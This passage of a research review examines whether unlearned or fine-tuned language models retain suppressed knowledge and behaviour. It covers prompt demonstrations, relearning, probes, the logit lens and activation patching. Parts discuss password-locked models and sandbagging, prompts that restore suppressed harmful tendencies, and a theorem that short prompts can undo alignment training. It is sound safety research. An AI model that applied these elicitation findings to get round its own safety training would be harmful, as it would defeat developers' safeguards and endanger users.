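A control model that never learned the removed facts is easiest to make when the facts are invented. In one of Thaker and colleagues' examples from TOFU, a single prompt asked for the names of two invented authors, one from the forget set and one from the retain set. A model retrained without the forget set named only the author from the retain set. The same prompt was also tested with ECO, a method that uses a classifier to detect questions about the forget set and corrupts them before the model reads them. ECO didn't corrupt the combined prompt, and the model named both authors. The retrained model's failure shows that the prompt didn't reveal the forgotten name, so the ECO model must have known it all along. This is expected, because ECO alters only the question.

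This question is harder to answer for real knowledge, because researchers rarely have a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch, under a $476,000 computing contract, to test whether filtering the training data makes a model safer to release. Their filtered models are also the closest thing to a control that was never trained on the knowledge WMDP's biology questions test.

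They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For the strictest version, they compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms from the WMDP biology forget set and discarded every document that contained at least two of them. This removed about 8 per cent of the documents from the main phase of training and 9 per cent from a shorter final phase. Filtering lowered the MMLU score by about one and a half points. The next table gives the scores of the unfiltered model and this strictly filtered one, without any examples in the prompt.

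| WMDP biology test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| All multiple-choice questions | 52.8% | 39.9% |
| Questions that other models could answer from the options alone | 73.3% | 49.1% |
| Remaining multiple-choice questions | 43.2% | 34.7% |
| Each option scored separately, without showing the others | 36.3% | 24.4% |

The filtered model scored 39.9 per cent on the full multiple-choice test although it had hardly seen the material. Many of the questions can be answered from the options alone. Always choosing the longest option gives 46 per cent, and three larger models scored between 50 and 55 per cent when they saw only the options. All three got the same 405 questions right, almost a third of the test. When the filtered model had to judge each option by itself, it could no longer compare them and scored no better than guessing.

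A score near 25 per cent on multiple-choice WMDP is therefore lower than missing knowledge alone would explain, at least in models of this kind. Many unlearned models score between 25 and 30, which suggests that the training removed their ordinary skill with multiple-choice questions as well as any knowledge. A prompt that restores only this skill could raise the score by ten points or more.

Diamant and colleagues' WMDP examples raised the ELM version of Zephyr from 26.6 to 39.7 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model scores about the same, so that gain doesn't require hazardous knowledge. The 55.8 per cent with school biology examples is well above the filtered model's score and harder to explain without such knowledge. The comparison is rough, because Zephyr is stronger than O'Brien and colleagues' models on general tests, and a version of Zephyr that never saw the hazardous material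 might score above 40 per cent.

O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered model scored low only because its training data contained fewer multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned one filtered and one unfiltered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents without the blocked terms. On the questions that are hard to answer with shortcuts, each model gained about two points, so the gap remained just under ten. The same reasoning applies to demonstrations, since practice in the format should help both models equally, while recovered knowledge should help only the model that once had it.

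The filtered models, like the unfiltered ones, could answer questions well when the researchers put the relevant abstract in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the WMDP forget set, and each was meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract. The result supports the prediction of "UnUnlearning" for the simplest case, in which the prompt contains the answer. A high score on such a test can't show that an unlearned model had kept the knowledge.

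They then added circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that changes a model's activations on harmful text until they are unrelated to the original ones. Models with this training did poorly even with the abstract in the prompt. Judged by this test alone, the filtered models would seem to know more than the circuit-broken ones, even though the filtered models had never learned the material.

Putting 16 solved questions in the prompt produced a similar reversal. The filtered models did better than models with circuit breaking on multiple choice, but worse when each option was scored separately. Disturbing the filtered models' activations in a way optimised to produce correct answers was also surprisingly effective on multiple choice, but not on separately scored options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the disturbance taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. They also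 found that training the filtered models on deliberately false biology often raised their scores, perhaps because the text directed them to the subject and helped them exploit clues in the options. An increase in multiple-choice accuracy is therefore weak evidence of recovered knowledge unless it is larger than the increase in a filtered model.

With a control, the recovered share becomes

(U − C) / (O − C),

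where U, O and C are the scores of the unlearned model, the original and the control, all with the same prompt. Suppose U is 50 and O is 70. If the control scores 45, only 20 per cent of the lost knowledge has come back. If it scores 50, there is no evidence that any has. A negative value means that the unlearned model does worse than one that never saw the data, probably because unlearning damaged something else.

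The filtered models are an imperfect control. The filter removed far more than the forget set, including harmless documents that contained two technical terms, so the models may know less biology than a model retrained with only the forget set removed. The filter also missed some relevant documents, since its list of terms caught 98 per cent of them in a test on labelled documents. The formula also works properly only if O and C have the same architecture and training, so Zephyr can't be compared directly with one of these models.

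### Facts that a model should still be able to use

Developers may not want a model to use hazardous knowledge they have removed, even when a user supplies it, but they may want it to use a removed private record or book chapter that appears in the prompt. For example, a company may have to delete a customer's details from the weights but still want the model to answer correctly when that customer pastes them into the prompt. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, tested whether unlearned models can do this.

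They made two models forget 5 per cent of the TOFU authors and then asked about those authors with and without the relevant fact in the prompt. A language model judged the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. They also trained a version of each model with an additional term in the loss,

λ · KL(p(· | q, c) ‖ p₀(· | q, c)),

averaged over the forget set. Here q is a question, c is the text containing the answer, and p and p₀ are the predictions of the current and original models. KL measures how far the two sets of predictions differ, and λ sets the weight of the term. It penalises the model for departing from the original's behaviour when the fact is in the prompt, while the ordinary forget loss still applies when it isn't.

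| Model | Method | Standard: fact absent | Standard: fact in prompt | With added term: fact absent | With added term: fact in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | NPO | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | RMU | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
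| Qwen3-8B | UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

The RMU models were almost useless even when the prompt contained the answer, and often wrote repeated fragments of words. The NPO models usually used the answer correctly, but not always. When one prompt stated that an author had grown up in Karachi, the NPO version of Gemma gave Tokyo as her childhood home. A model retrained without the forget set should easily read the city from the prompt, so by the strict standard of unlearning these failures are damage rather than success.

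Demonstrations can't test what knowledge remains in the standard RMU models because, like the collapsed Yi-6B model, they can't use their prompts. The RMU models with the added term answered correctly almost every time when the prompt contained the fact but still had almost no recall of it when it didn't, so they would be much better subjects for such a test.

The added term weakened forgetting under NPO, raising scores by 0.06 on both models when the prompt left out the fact. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that making a model better at using its prompt can weaken forgetting. They also tested longer and noisier passages and prompts with conflicting statements. The new versions did less well than with a clean statement of the fact, but still better than the standard versions. The models tested have at most eight billion parameters.

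### A test that isolates recovery

A good experiment would put each test question to the same models in several different prompts.

| Text before the question | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Gives the starting score and the share of questions answered |
| Irrelevant filler of the same length as the examples | Shows whether any extra text disrupts the suppression |
| Solved questions from an unrelated subject | Shows the effect of the format and of a willingness to answer |
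| Solved questions on the topic, about other facts | Tests for in-context relearning |
| The fact itself | Confirms that the model can still use its prompt |

Sondej and colleagues split a question set in half, which helps keep the test answers out of the examples on the topic but may not be enough. Two questions about the same virus can share a detail, and one may rule out a wrong option in the other. Giving the same prompts to a control model never trained on the topic would reveal most such leaks, because its score would rise too.

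Unlike this control, the unlearned model has been through training that may have damaged its general abilities or its willingness to answer. Applying the same unlearning procedure to the control would solve this problem. O'Brien and colleagues have released suitable models: an unfiltered and a filtered model, each with and without circuit breaking. They used them to compare safeguards, but the models could also be used to measure recovery. If the unfiltered circuit-broken model did better than the filtered circuit-broken model when both had topic examples in the prompt, that would be good evidence that knowledge had survived circuit breaking. The match wouldn't be exact, since circuit breaking may do less to a model that has little hazardous knowledge to disrupt.

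For every prompt, the experimenter should report the share of questions answered, the accuracy on those questions and the accuracy under a forced choice. Scoring each option separately would help to rule out guessing from the options. If examples on the topic raise the unlearned model's score no more than unrelated examples do, the knowledge may still have returned, as it did in the LLMU models, but not because of the examples' topic. The control's accuracy on the newly answered questions would show whether the model knew the answers or guessed them.

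The number of test questions also matters. With 95 questions, the difference between two independent accuracies of about 40 per cent has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so a recovery of ten points could easily be chance. With WMDP's 1,270 biology questions, the standard error is about 2 points. Trying dozens of prompts and reporting the best one also inflates the result, unless the experimenter chooses the prompt on one set of questions and measures recovery on another.

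## Do examples also restore behaviour that fine-tuning suppressed?

Five solved biology questions don't contain the answer to a sixth, so a model that gets the sixth right may be drawing on knowledge in its weights. This check doesn't work for a behaviour such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and endorsing what they already believe, because five flattering answers show the model everything it needs to copy. If the model then flatters the user, its output looks the same whether it has returned to an old habit or is only continuing in the style of its prompt.

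*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't itself supply the capability. Asking a model to translate French words as a professional would is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. By this standard, a prompt with five examples of flattering answers is a poor test of whether a model is still sycophantic, because the examples supply the whole behaviour.

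A never-trained control also helps less than it does with facts. Suppose that, after the same examples, the original model flatters the user in 90 per cent of its answers and a model that never saw flattery in training does so in 88 per cent. A share of recovery calculated from that two-point difference would be mostly noise. The number of examples needed could be more informative. If the unlearned model reverts after one example and the control needs five, the unlearned model probably kept something from its earlier training. Another test is whether the examples bring back related behaviour that they didn't show. After examples of excessive praise for poems, for instance, a model might also start to abandon correct answers when the user objects.

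### Animal abuse and sycophancy

Sondej and colleagues, who tested unlearned models with solved biology questions, also tried to remove sycophancy and the willingness to describe cruelty to animals. For animal cruelty, the forget set was 371 requests with harmful responses from BeaverTails, a public dataset of requests and responses labelled for harm. They chose this category because it needs no specialist knowledge, so they could target a tendency without also removing a skill. For sycophancy, the forget set was 250 flattering responses.

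Each forget example has a harmless counterpart. For animal abuse, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote every request and response to change the harmful idea and as little else as possible, for example turning "torture" into "nurture". For sycophancy, the counterpart is an impartial answer to the same prompt. If training damaged a model's general ability to discuss animals or answer those prompts, its loss on the counterparts would rise, so the pairing steers training towards removing the tendency itself.

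Sondej and colleagues tested demonstrations only on WMDP biology and animal abuse, because they had limited computing power. They tested sycophancy with further fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether demonstrations bring it back. The animal-abuse demonstrations were harmful requests with harmful responses, separate from both the forget set and the 128 test examples. The score is again an average token probability, here for held-out harmful responses. The last column gives the share of the gap closed, calculated as for biology.

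| Model | Method | No demonstrations | 5 | 10 | Share of gap closed with 5, then 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original model | 0.156 | 0.200 | 0.202 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 0.004 | 0.178 | 0.186 | 86%, 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NPO | 0.119 | 0.145 | 0.151 | none |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SimNPO | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.031 | none |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gradient difference | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.030 | none |
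| Llama-3.1-8B | UNDIAL | 0.156 | 0.199 | 0.202 | no gap to close |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RepSelect | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.010 | none |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Original model | 0.128 | 0.144 | 0.148 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | UNDIAL | 0.046 | 0.145 | 0.149 | all |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Gradient difference | 0.003 | 0.036 | 0.073 | 14%, 40% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | NPO | 0.078 | 0.079 | 0.085 | none |
| Qwen3.5-9B | RMU | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.015 | none |
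| Qwen3.5-9B | SimNPO | 0.164 | 0.176 | 0.178 | no gap to close |
| Qwen3.5-9B | RepSelect | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | none |

The animal abuse results on Llama are almost the reverse of those for biology. For biology, five demonstrations closed 98 per cent of the gap for NPO and 23 per cent for RMU. For animal abuse, they closed 86 per cent for RMU and none for NPO. Recovery under RMU also depended on the model, since demonstrations had little effect on Qwen. A method that resists demonstrations on one kind of material may therefore not resist them on another.

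These scores can't distinguish imitation from recovery. The demonstrations raised the score of the original Llama, which had no suppressed behaviour to recover, from 0.156 to 0.200, so some of the increase in the unlearned models may also be imitation. Sondej and colleagues describe the demonstrations as teaching the model the harmful behaviour. But demonstrations don't always lead to imitation. The SimNPO version of Llama saw the same examples and stayed at 0.031, although its training had pushed it away from such responses.

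The score also depends on ordinary fluency as well as the tendency. A harmful response consists mostly of common words, many of which a model with no tendency towards cruelty could still predict easily. RMU's initial score of 0.004 therefore suggests that its predictions had broken down on this kind of text, as expected from a method that scrambles activations. Part of the rise to 0.178 may be recovered fluency. The sycophancy data would allow a better measure, because each prompt has both a flattering and an impartial answer. If demonstrations raised the probability of both, the model would have regained fluency, whereas a rise for only the flattering answer would point to a return of the tendency.

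This score is an average per token, so small differences compound over a whole response. A particular 50-token response is about 340 times less likely at 0.178 per token than at 0.200. The RMU version of Llama had therefore come close to the original model's behaviour without matching it.

Tendencies may also be harder to target with unlearning. Before unlearning, Sondej and colleagues briefly train a small add-on to bring out the unwanted behaviour, then calculate RepSelect's changes with the add-on active. Leaving out this step made no difference on WMDP, but it reduced the unlearning effect by between 14 and 66 per cent on sycophancy, animal abuse and a set of facts about real people. They explain that biology knowledge appears in a model's output by default but harmful tendencies are mostly suppressed, so unlearning can miss them. This doesn't explain the result for facts about real people,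 which are also knowledge.

### Capabilities locked behind a password

A few lines are enough to show a model how to flatter someone but not to teach it to program, so if one example turns a model that writes bad programs into one that writes good ones, most of the skill must already have been in the weights. Greenblatt and colleagues built models that they knew had such hidden skills. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write good programs when the prompt contained a particular sentence, the password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker 1-billion-parameter model. They did the same with mathematics, critiques of faulty code and MMLU. Most of the prompts for the weak behaviour contained a wrong password, so the model had to learn the right one.

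The right password restores the capability without changing the weights, so these models are a clear case of suppression. Greenblatt and colleagues tried to restore it without the password, mostly by fine-tuning. For tasks with long answers, one worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred examples. An MMLU answer is a single letter, and a model that knows every answer is only four times as likely to give the correct letter as one that guesses. A correct letter is therefore much weaker evidence than a working program of which kind of answer the training is meant to produce.

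Fine-tuning on one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and examples from one domain usually unlocked the rest even when each domain had its own password. On two of the four tasks, training on a few of the weak model's own answers slightly raised accuracy. The model could hardly have learned the skill from such poor answers, so the extra training must have disrupted the lock. Irrelevant filler text had a similar effect on models unlearned with ELM.

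All of this is relearning by fine-tuning, and there is much less evidence about demonstrations in the prompt. In the MMLU experiment, every prompt contained one correctly solved question. This didn't restore the capability, while fine-tuning on a few hundred examples restored most of it. The researchers conclude that few-shot prompting is sometimes not enough. But they tested only one demonstration, and they had trained the locked model to answer badly on prompts that contained it. They don't report the same comparison for the other tasks. They also warn that their models are a poor fit for testing prompts, because they made no special effort to harden them against prompting.

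Locks added by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to open. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models of 18 million parameters to apply sequences of simple functions to short lists of numbers. Some learned the skill before the lock, while others learned both together from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock to the same extent, though still a small number. A capability hidden in some other way might be even harder to find, since a password gives the model a very simple rule for when to use the capability.

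Later work found that a prompt can partly restore a password-locked capability without worked examples. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) studies sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability. The researchers trained one model to answer correctly with a password and incorrectly without it. They then made a second version with circuit breaking, so that its internal activations would also differ when the password was absent. As a starting point for their own method, they supplied the beginning of the model's response, which partly recovered the suppressed capability. A test of demonstrations on a locked model would therefore need to include this simpler intervention as a control.

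### A thin change over an old skill

Password-locked models are artificial, so they don't show what ordinary fine-tuning does to an old capability. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small models trained on tasks they could fully control. They concluded that fine-tuning often leaves the old capability in place and adds a small transformation, which they call a wrapper, to its output.

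In their main experiment, a model first learned to count how often a letter, such as "a", occurs in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count "b" on strings in which "b" always occurred one more time than "a". The model could solve the new task by counting "a" as before and adding one. This shortcut failed on strings without the fixed difference, so the researchers could use those strings to tell whether the model was actually counting "b".

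They looked for the wrapper by pruning (deleting parts of the network). After fine-tuning with a small learning rate (the size of each change to the weights), deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count "a" and made it worse at the new task. Deletion adds no information, so the rest of the network must still have held the old skill. Simple linear probes could also read the count of "a" from the intermediate layers of most of the fine-tuned models. Larger learning rates sometimes changed the underlying computation, so fine-tuning does not always produce a wrapper, though gentle fine-tuning commonly does.

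Retraining gave more mixed evidence. The fine-tuned model relearned to count "a" in 100 to 1,000 steps when its original training had included plenty of practice at counting "b", but took about 3,000 steps when that training had included very little. A comparison model that had learned only to count "b" needed about 4,500 steps, and succeeded only with the larger learning rate. The retained skill therefore reduced the number of steps by only about a third in the low-practice case, which is where the researchers had found the wrapper.

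The researchers repeated the retraining test with models that write short children's stories. They trained the models to write stories with features such as plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop producing twists, and then retrained them to produce twists again. The control had not been trained on stories with twists before retraining. In two of the six settings, fine-tuning lowered the share of stories with twists to 12 per cent, the same as the control's starting share. After 30 steps of retraining, those two models reached 44 and 56 per cent, against 31 for the control. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, at 81 per cent. Nearly all the published percentages correspond to whole sixteenths, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories. The difference between 56 and 31 per cent may therefore be only four stories, although all six fine-tuned models were ahead of the control after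 30 steps.

The control produced an occasional twist without having seen any, so a few twists after fine-tuning don't prove that a suppressed habit survived.

Jain and colleagues didn't test demonstrations, which won't necessarily overcome a wrapper. A password lock depends on the prompt, so another prompt might get around it. But a wrapper that adds one to every count operates whatever the prompt contains, so it could keep changing the output despite demonstrations, even though the old skill is intact beneath it. Pruning or retraining can undo both kinds of wrapper. This could help explain why demonstrations fail on some models that recover quickly with fine-tuning, but none of these studies tested this explanation directly.

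Newer work supports the general picture for larger models. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue that training with DPO or NPO makes toxic text less likely but leaves the underlying features in the model. They cite evidence that linear probes still find those features and that brief fine-tuning can bring the toxicity back. Their own models had at most about two billion parameters. They tested recovery with fine-tuning, changes to activations and optimised prompts, so their results don't show whether ordinary demonstrations would restore the toxicity.

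### Does a rare behaviour always come back?

If suppression leaves some small chance of the old behaviour, a long enough prompt might always restore it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a version of this claim. They give every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness, and write the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

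P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊.

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model reads any prompt. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero, though it may be tiny.
- P₋ behaves badly after every possible prompt, with an average score of at most γ, a negative number.
- Text from P₋ remains distinguishable from text that P₊ would produce. Each further sentence adds, on average, more than β to the logarithm of how much better P₋ explains the text than P₊ does.

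Under these assumptions, for any ε above zero there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The prompt needs about

(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences. The reasoning is the same as in the arithmetic of latent tasks, with r = e^β and each sentence typical of P₋ counting as one example.

Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments on Llama models that log(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20, which puts α between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹³. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of between one and seven sentences. Making the behaviour a million times rarer would add fewer than three sentences, even at the lowest β. Keeping the best-behaved of n responses doesn't help much either, since it adds only log(n)/β sentences. The behaviour is harder to bring out in a conversation, because each well-behaved reply from the model becomes evidence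 for the good component.

Training can also affect β. Wolf and colleagues estimated that it was about five times larger in a chat model trained on human preferences than in the same model before that training. If β rises fivefold, log(1/α) has to rise more than fivefold before a longer prompt becomes necessary. They therefore conjectured that preference training could make a behaviour much rarer and still leave it as easy to bring out. Demonstrations in a prompt can weaken the effect of refusal training in some models.

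In their main demonstration, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and put sentences it generated into the prompt of the ordinary chat model. Their formula, once fitted to the results, predicted that about three sentences would change the model's behaviour, which was close to the number it took. A standard instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

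This fits the theorem but doesn't confirm its account of what happens inside the model. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used the disagreeable copy as a substitute, as they acknowledge. The chat model may have contained a disagreeable component that gained weight, or it may have imitated the tone of the sentences in the prompt. Either would make its output more like the disagreeable copy's as the prompt grew.

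The theorem also assumes more than its popular summary, according to which any behaviour with a nonzero probability can be brought back. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of being rude in each sentence, whatever came before. Rude sentences in the prompt make further rudeness no more likely. This model has no lasting rude component for the prompt to select, so the theorem doesn't apply. Real language models do respond to earlier text, but a nonzero probability alone doesn't show that they contain a component that stays bad after every prompt. Training might also leave a component that is rude for a sentence or two and then apologises, which would break the second assumption.

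The theorem also does not cover skill, so a model may start to answer like an expert in a forbidden subject and still get the answers wrong.

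## Is the knowledge still represented inside the model?

Researchers with access to a model's activations and weights can check whether a fact the model no longer outputs is still represented inside it. They can try to read the fact from the activations, copy activations from the original model into the unlearned one, or fine-tune the unlearned model briefly and test what knowledge returns. All of these methods can miss knowledge the model still has, and most can also produce false positives.

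### Reading answers with a probe

Lynch and colleagues fitted a linear probe at every layer of the *Who's Harry Potter* model and of the original Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each probe computes a weighted sum of the layer's activations at the last token of the prompt and uses the total to pick an answer. The test used 1,239 trivia questions about the Harry Potter books, each with one right and one wrong answer. It had an easy version and a hard version, in which the wrong answers were more plausible and closer to the world of the books.

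On the easy questions, the probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original, and more accurate than the original model's own answers. On the hard questions, they were slightly less accurate on the unlearned model than on the original, but still more accurate than the original model's own answers. Lynch and colleagues conclude that the right answer can often be read from inside the unlearned model even when the model answers wrongly.

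The standard objection is that a probe may learn the answers itself. Llama-2-7B represents each token by 4,096 numbers at every layer, so a linear probe has more adjustable weights than this test has questions. Such a probe can usually fit any set of labels, including random ones, so its accuracy on the questions used to fit it is not evidence that the model still has the knowledge. Accuracy on new questions is better evidence, but the probe may still rely on something other than knowledge of the books. A probe that had only learned to detect implausible answers would do well on the easy questions and worse on the hard ones.

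The best control is to fit the same kind of probe to a model that was never trained on the books. If that probe does equally well, the answers come from clues in the questions or from general knowledge. Lynch and colleagues report no such control. They also tried a second kind of probe, which finds a direction in the activations along which two contradictory statements get opposite values. It is trained without the right answers, which are used only to decide which end of the direction means "true". On easy questions, these probes also beat the original model's own answers, but their accuracy on the unlearned model varied a lot between layers. On hard questions, they barely matched the models' own answers.

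The unlearned model also answered the trivia questions about as well as the original when asked directly. Those answers already showed that it still had the knowledge, so the probe results are mostly confirmation. Recovering answers with a probe from a model that fails the questions would be stronger evidence of hidden knowledge.

A probe can also fail to find knowledge that a model still has. Li and colleagues reported that a probe could not recover hazardous knowledge from a model unlearned with RMU, yet Doshi and Stickland restored almost all of an RMU model's biology score by fine-tuning the model on ordinary web text. A probe uses only the activations that a particular prompt produces. If unlearning scrambles those activations, the probe cannot recover the knowledge, even if the weights that hold it are intact.

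### An answer that disappears in the last layer

The logit lens needs no training, so it can't learn the answers itself. It passes the activations from a middle layer straight to the model's final step, which converts them into scores for possible next tokens. The top-scoring token is roughly what the model would output if it stopped at that layer.

Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, applied the lens to Llama 2 and Mistral models that they had trained to forget on request. Each prompt marked something to forget and then asked a question. The models were trained to reply "forgot" if the marked item was the answer and to answer normally otherwise. When the researchers asked where the Eiffel Tower is, the word "Paris" appeared inside the model whether the prompt had marked "Paris" or "Japan". With "Paris" marked, "forgot" replaced it only in the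 last layer. The researchers conclude that the models "pretend to forget".

This is clearly suppression, but the training made that almost inevitable. The model still has to answer "Paris" whenever the prompt marks something else, so it has to retain the fact. NPO and RMU don't require this, and the internal representations of models trained with them may be quite different.

The averages are also less striking than the example. Takashiro and colleagues counted the layers in which the right answer was the top-scoring token. By their formula, the average was between 0.02 and 0.06 layers per question for questions about real authors, the kind used in training, and between 0.14 and 0.42 for general facts. When the prompt marks the answer as the thing to forget, the model may also just be copying that word from the prompt. The version of the Eiffel Tower prompt that marks "Japan" rules this out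 for that example, but the averages for forgotten items don't rule it out.

A low count from the lens is weak evidence that a model has lost knowledge. When the researchers trained only the last layer, the count on the same two kinds of question fell to between 0.00 and 0.05, which they interpret as more aggressive forgetting. But training the last layer leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so they still contain any knowledge they held before. The lens assumes that middle layers encode words the same way the last layer does, so it can miss an answer that they encode differently.

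### Copying parts of the original model

Probes and lenses can find information in a model, but they don't show whether the rest of the model can use it. Patching tests this by copying activations from the original model into the unlearned one. Researchers can also copy weights, restoring one group at a time. If restoring a small part brings back the answer, the rest of the unlearned model can still carry out the other steps needed to produce it.

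Hong, Zou and colleagues used both techniques in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024). In *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), Song, Liu and colleagues take such studies to suggest that fine-tuning disables a shared route for retrieving facts but leaves the individual facts in place. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025), Hong, Yu and colleagues looked for traces of particular concepts in the weights. These traces exist whether or not a prompt activates them, so this method avoids the main weakness of probes. But researchers can check only the traces they know how to find, and they could miss knowledge spread thinly over many weights.

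Patching has a different weakness. If the original model has already retrieved "Lima" by the layer from which researchers copy activations, the copied activations give the unlearned model the answer. Hendel and colleagues avoided this in their work on task vectors by recording the activation on a dummy query, but researchers testing unlearning often copy activations from the same question they ask the unlearned model.

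In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model pretrained on a very large collection of images to sort pictures into ten classes, then applied 12 unlearning methods separately to make it forget one class, birds. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a long list of features of which only a few are active at once, to find the 20 features most specific to birds. Deleting those features from the original classifier cut its accuracy on birds by at least 95 percentage points and barely affected the other classes.

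To test an unlearned model, they showed it and the original the same photograph and changed each bird feature to

u + α(o − u),

where u is its value in the unlearned model, o is its value in the original, and α is the strength of the intervention. The remaining layers of the unlearned model then classified the result. Most methods had lowered accuracy on birds to zero or near it, and for most of them the intervention raised it above 80 per cent in at least one layer. Jang and colleagues conclude that these methods only suppress the class.

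However, the intervention had nearly the same effect on a model that Jang and colleagues had fine-tuned again from the pretrained version without any of the dataset's bird pictures. Its accuracy on birds rose from zero to between 96 and 99.6 per cent, depending on the layer. They attribute this to bird features the model inherited from pretraining, which is plausible. But the test also inserts information from the original model, which has just recognised a bird in the same photograph. It inserts a lot, because they set α to 10. If a feature is 0.5 in the unlearned model and 2 in the original, its new value is 15.5, almost eight times the original's.

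High accuracy after this intervention shows that the later layers still turn strong bird features into the answer "bird", but not that the unlearned model can form those features from a photograph. With EU-K, a method that resets some layers, accuracy stayed at zero after the intervention. That model's later layers no longer respond to the inserted features, but its earlier layers may still represent birds. By the strict standard, only a result well above the retrained model's would be evidence of leftover knowledge, and on this dataset the retrained model's score was too close to the maximum for any method to score much higher.

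### J-Access

Song and colleagues tried to turn an internal readout into a score that predicts what will happen to a model later. Their measure, J-Access, uses a refinement of the logit lens. Instead of assuming that all layers encode words alike, it estimates how the later layers would transform an activation. The estimate is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in a late layer changes when each number in an earlier layer changes slightly, averaged over ordinary text. Multiplying the earlier activations h by this table J, rescaling them and applying the final step W gives a score for every token:

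scores = W · Norm(J · h).

The test questions come from TOFU and point to a forgotten author without naming them. J-Access counts a question as a hit if any part of the author's name is among the ten highest-scoring tokens, at any of the chosen positions and in any of a set of middle and late layers. It leaves out questions on which the model prints the name, since ordinary tests already catch those. If A is the share of hits, then

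J-Access = (A of the unlearned model − A of the retrained model) / (A of the original − A of the retrained model),

with all three measured on the same questions. For hit rates of 40, 10 and 60 per cent in the unlearned, retrained and original models, J-Access is 0.6. A score of 1 means as much access as in the original model, and 0 means no more than in a model that never saw the authors. The retrained model thus provides the control that Lynch and colleagues' probes lacked.

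Song and colleagues scored 398 public models made with eight unlearning methods at many settings. Of these, 85 per cent had a higher hit rate than the retrained model, and the median J-Access was 0.69.

| Method | Models above the retrained model | Significantly above | Median J-Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| IdkNLL | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| UNDIAL | 100% | 96% | 0.88 |
| RMU | 83% | 67% | 0.88 |
| AltPO | 85% | 67% | 0.75 |
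| SimNPO | 98% | 88% | 0.62 |
| Gradient difference | 85% | 68% | 0.62 |
| IdkDPO | 87% | 78% | 0.59 |
| NPO | 46% | 26% | 0.00 |

IdkNLL trains a model to reply "I don't know" with plain fine-tuning, IdkDPO does the same with DPO, and AltPO trains it to prefer alternative answers. IdkNLL's median of 1.00 is to be expected from training that only changes the reply. NPO's median of zero is more surprising, since five demonstrations restored almost all of an NPO model's biology score in Sondej and colleagues' experiment. Facts about TOFU's invented authors may be easier to erase than biology because the model learned them only in a late round of fine-tuning. Some NPO models may also score lower because they are too damaged to process the questions properly.

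The readout passed several checks. It showed no signal for comparable invented authors whom the models had never seen, and the results held when the researchers recomputed the Jacobian for the unlearned models. It also agreed fairly well (correlation −0.72) with the Unlearning Depth Score, a patching-based measure on which higher values mean deeper deletion.

To test whether J-Access predicts recovery, Song and colleagues fine-tuned some of the models on questions about part of the set of forgotten authors, then tested them on questions about the rest. They gave the retrained model the same fine-tuning and subtracted its gains from those of the other models. Models with higher J-Access tended to recover in fewer steps (a rank correlation of −0.70) and to recover more (0.35). The correlation with the amount recovered was 0.45 when they compared models made with the same method, and 0.71 when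 the readout also searched for words from the answers.

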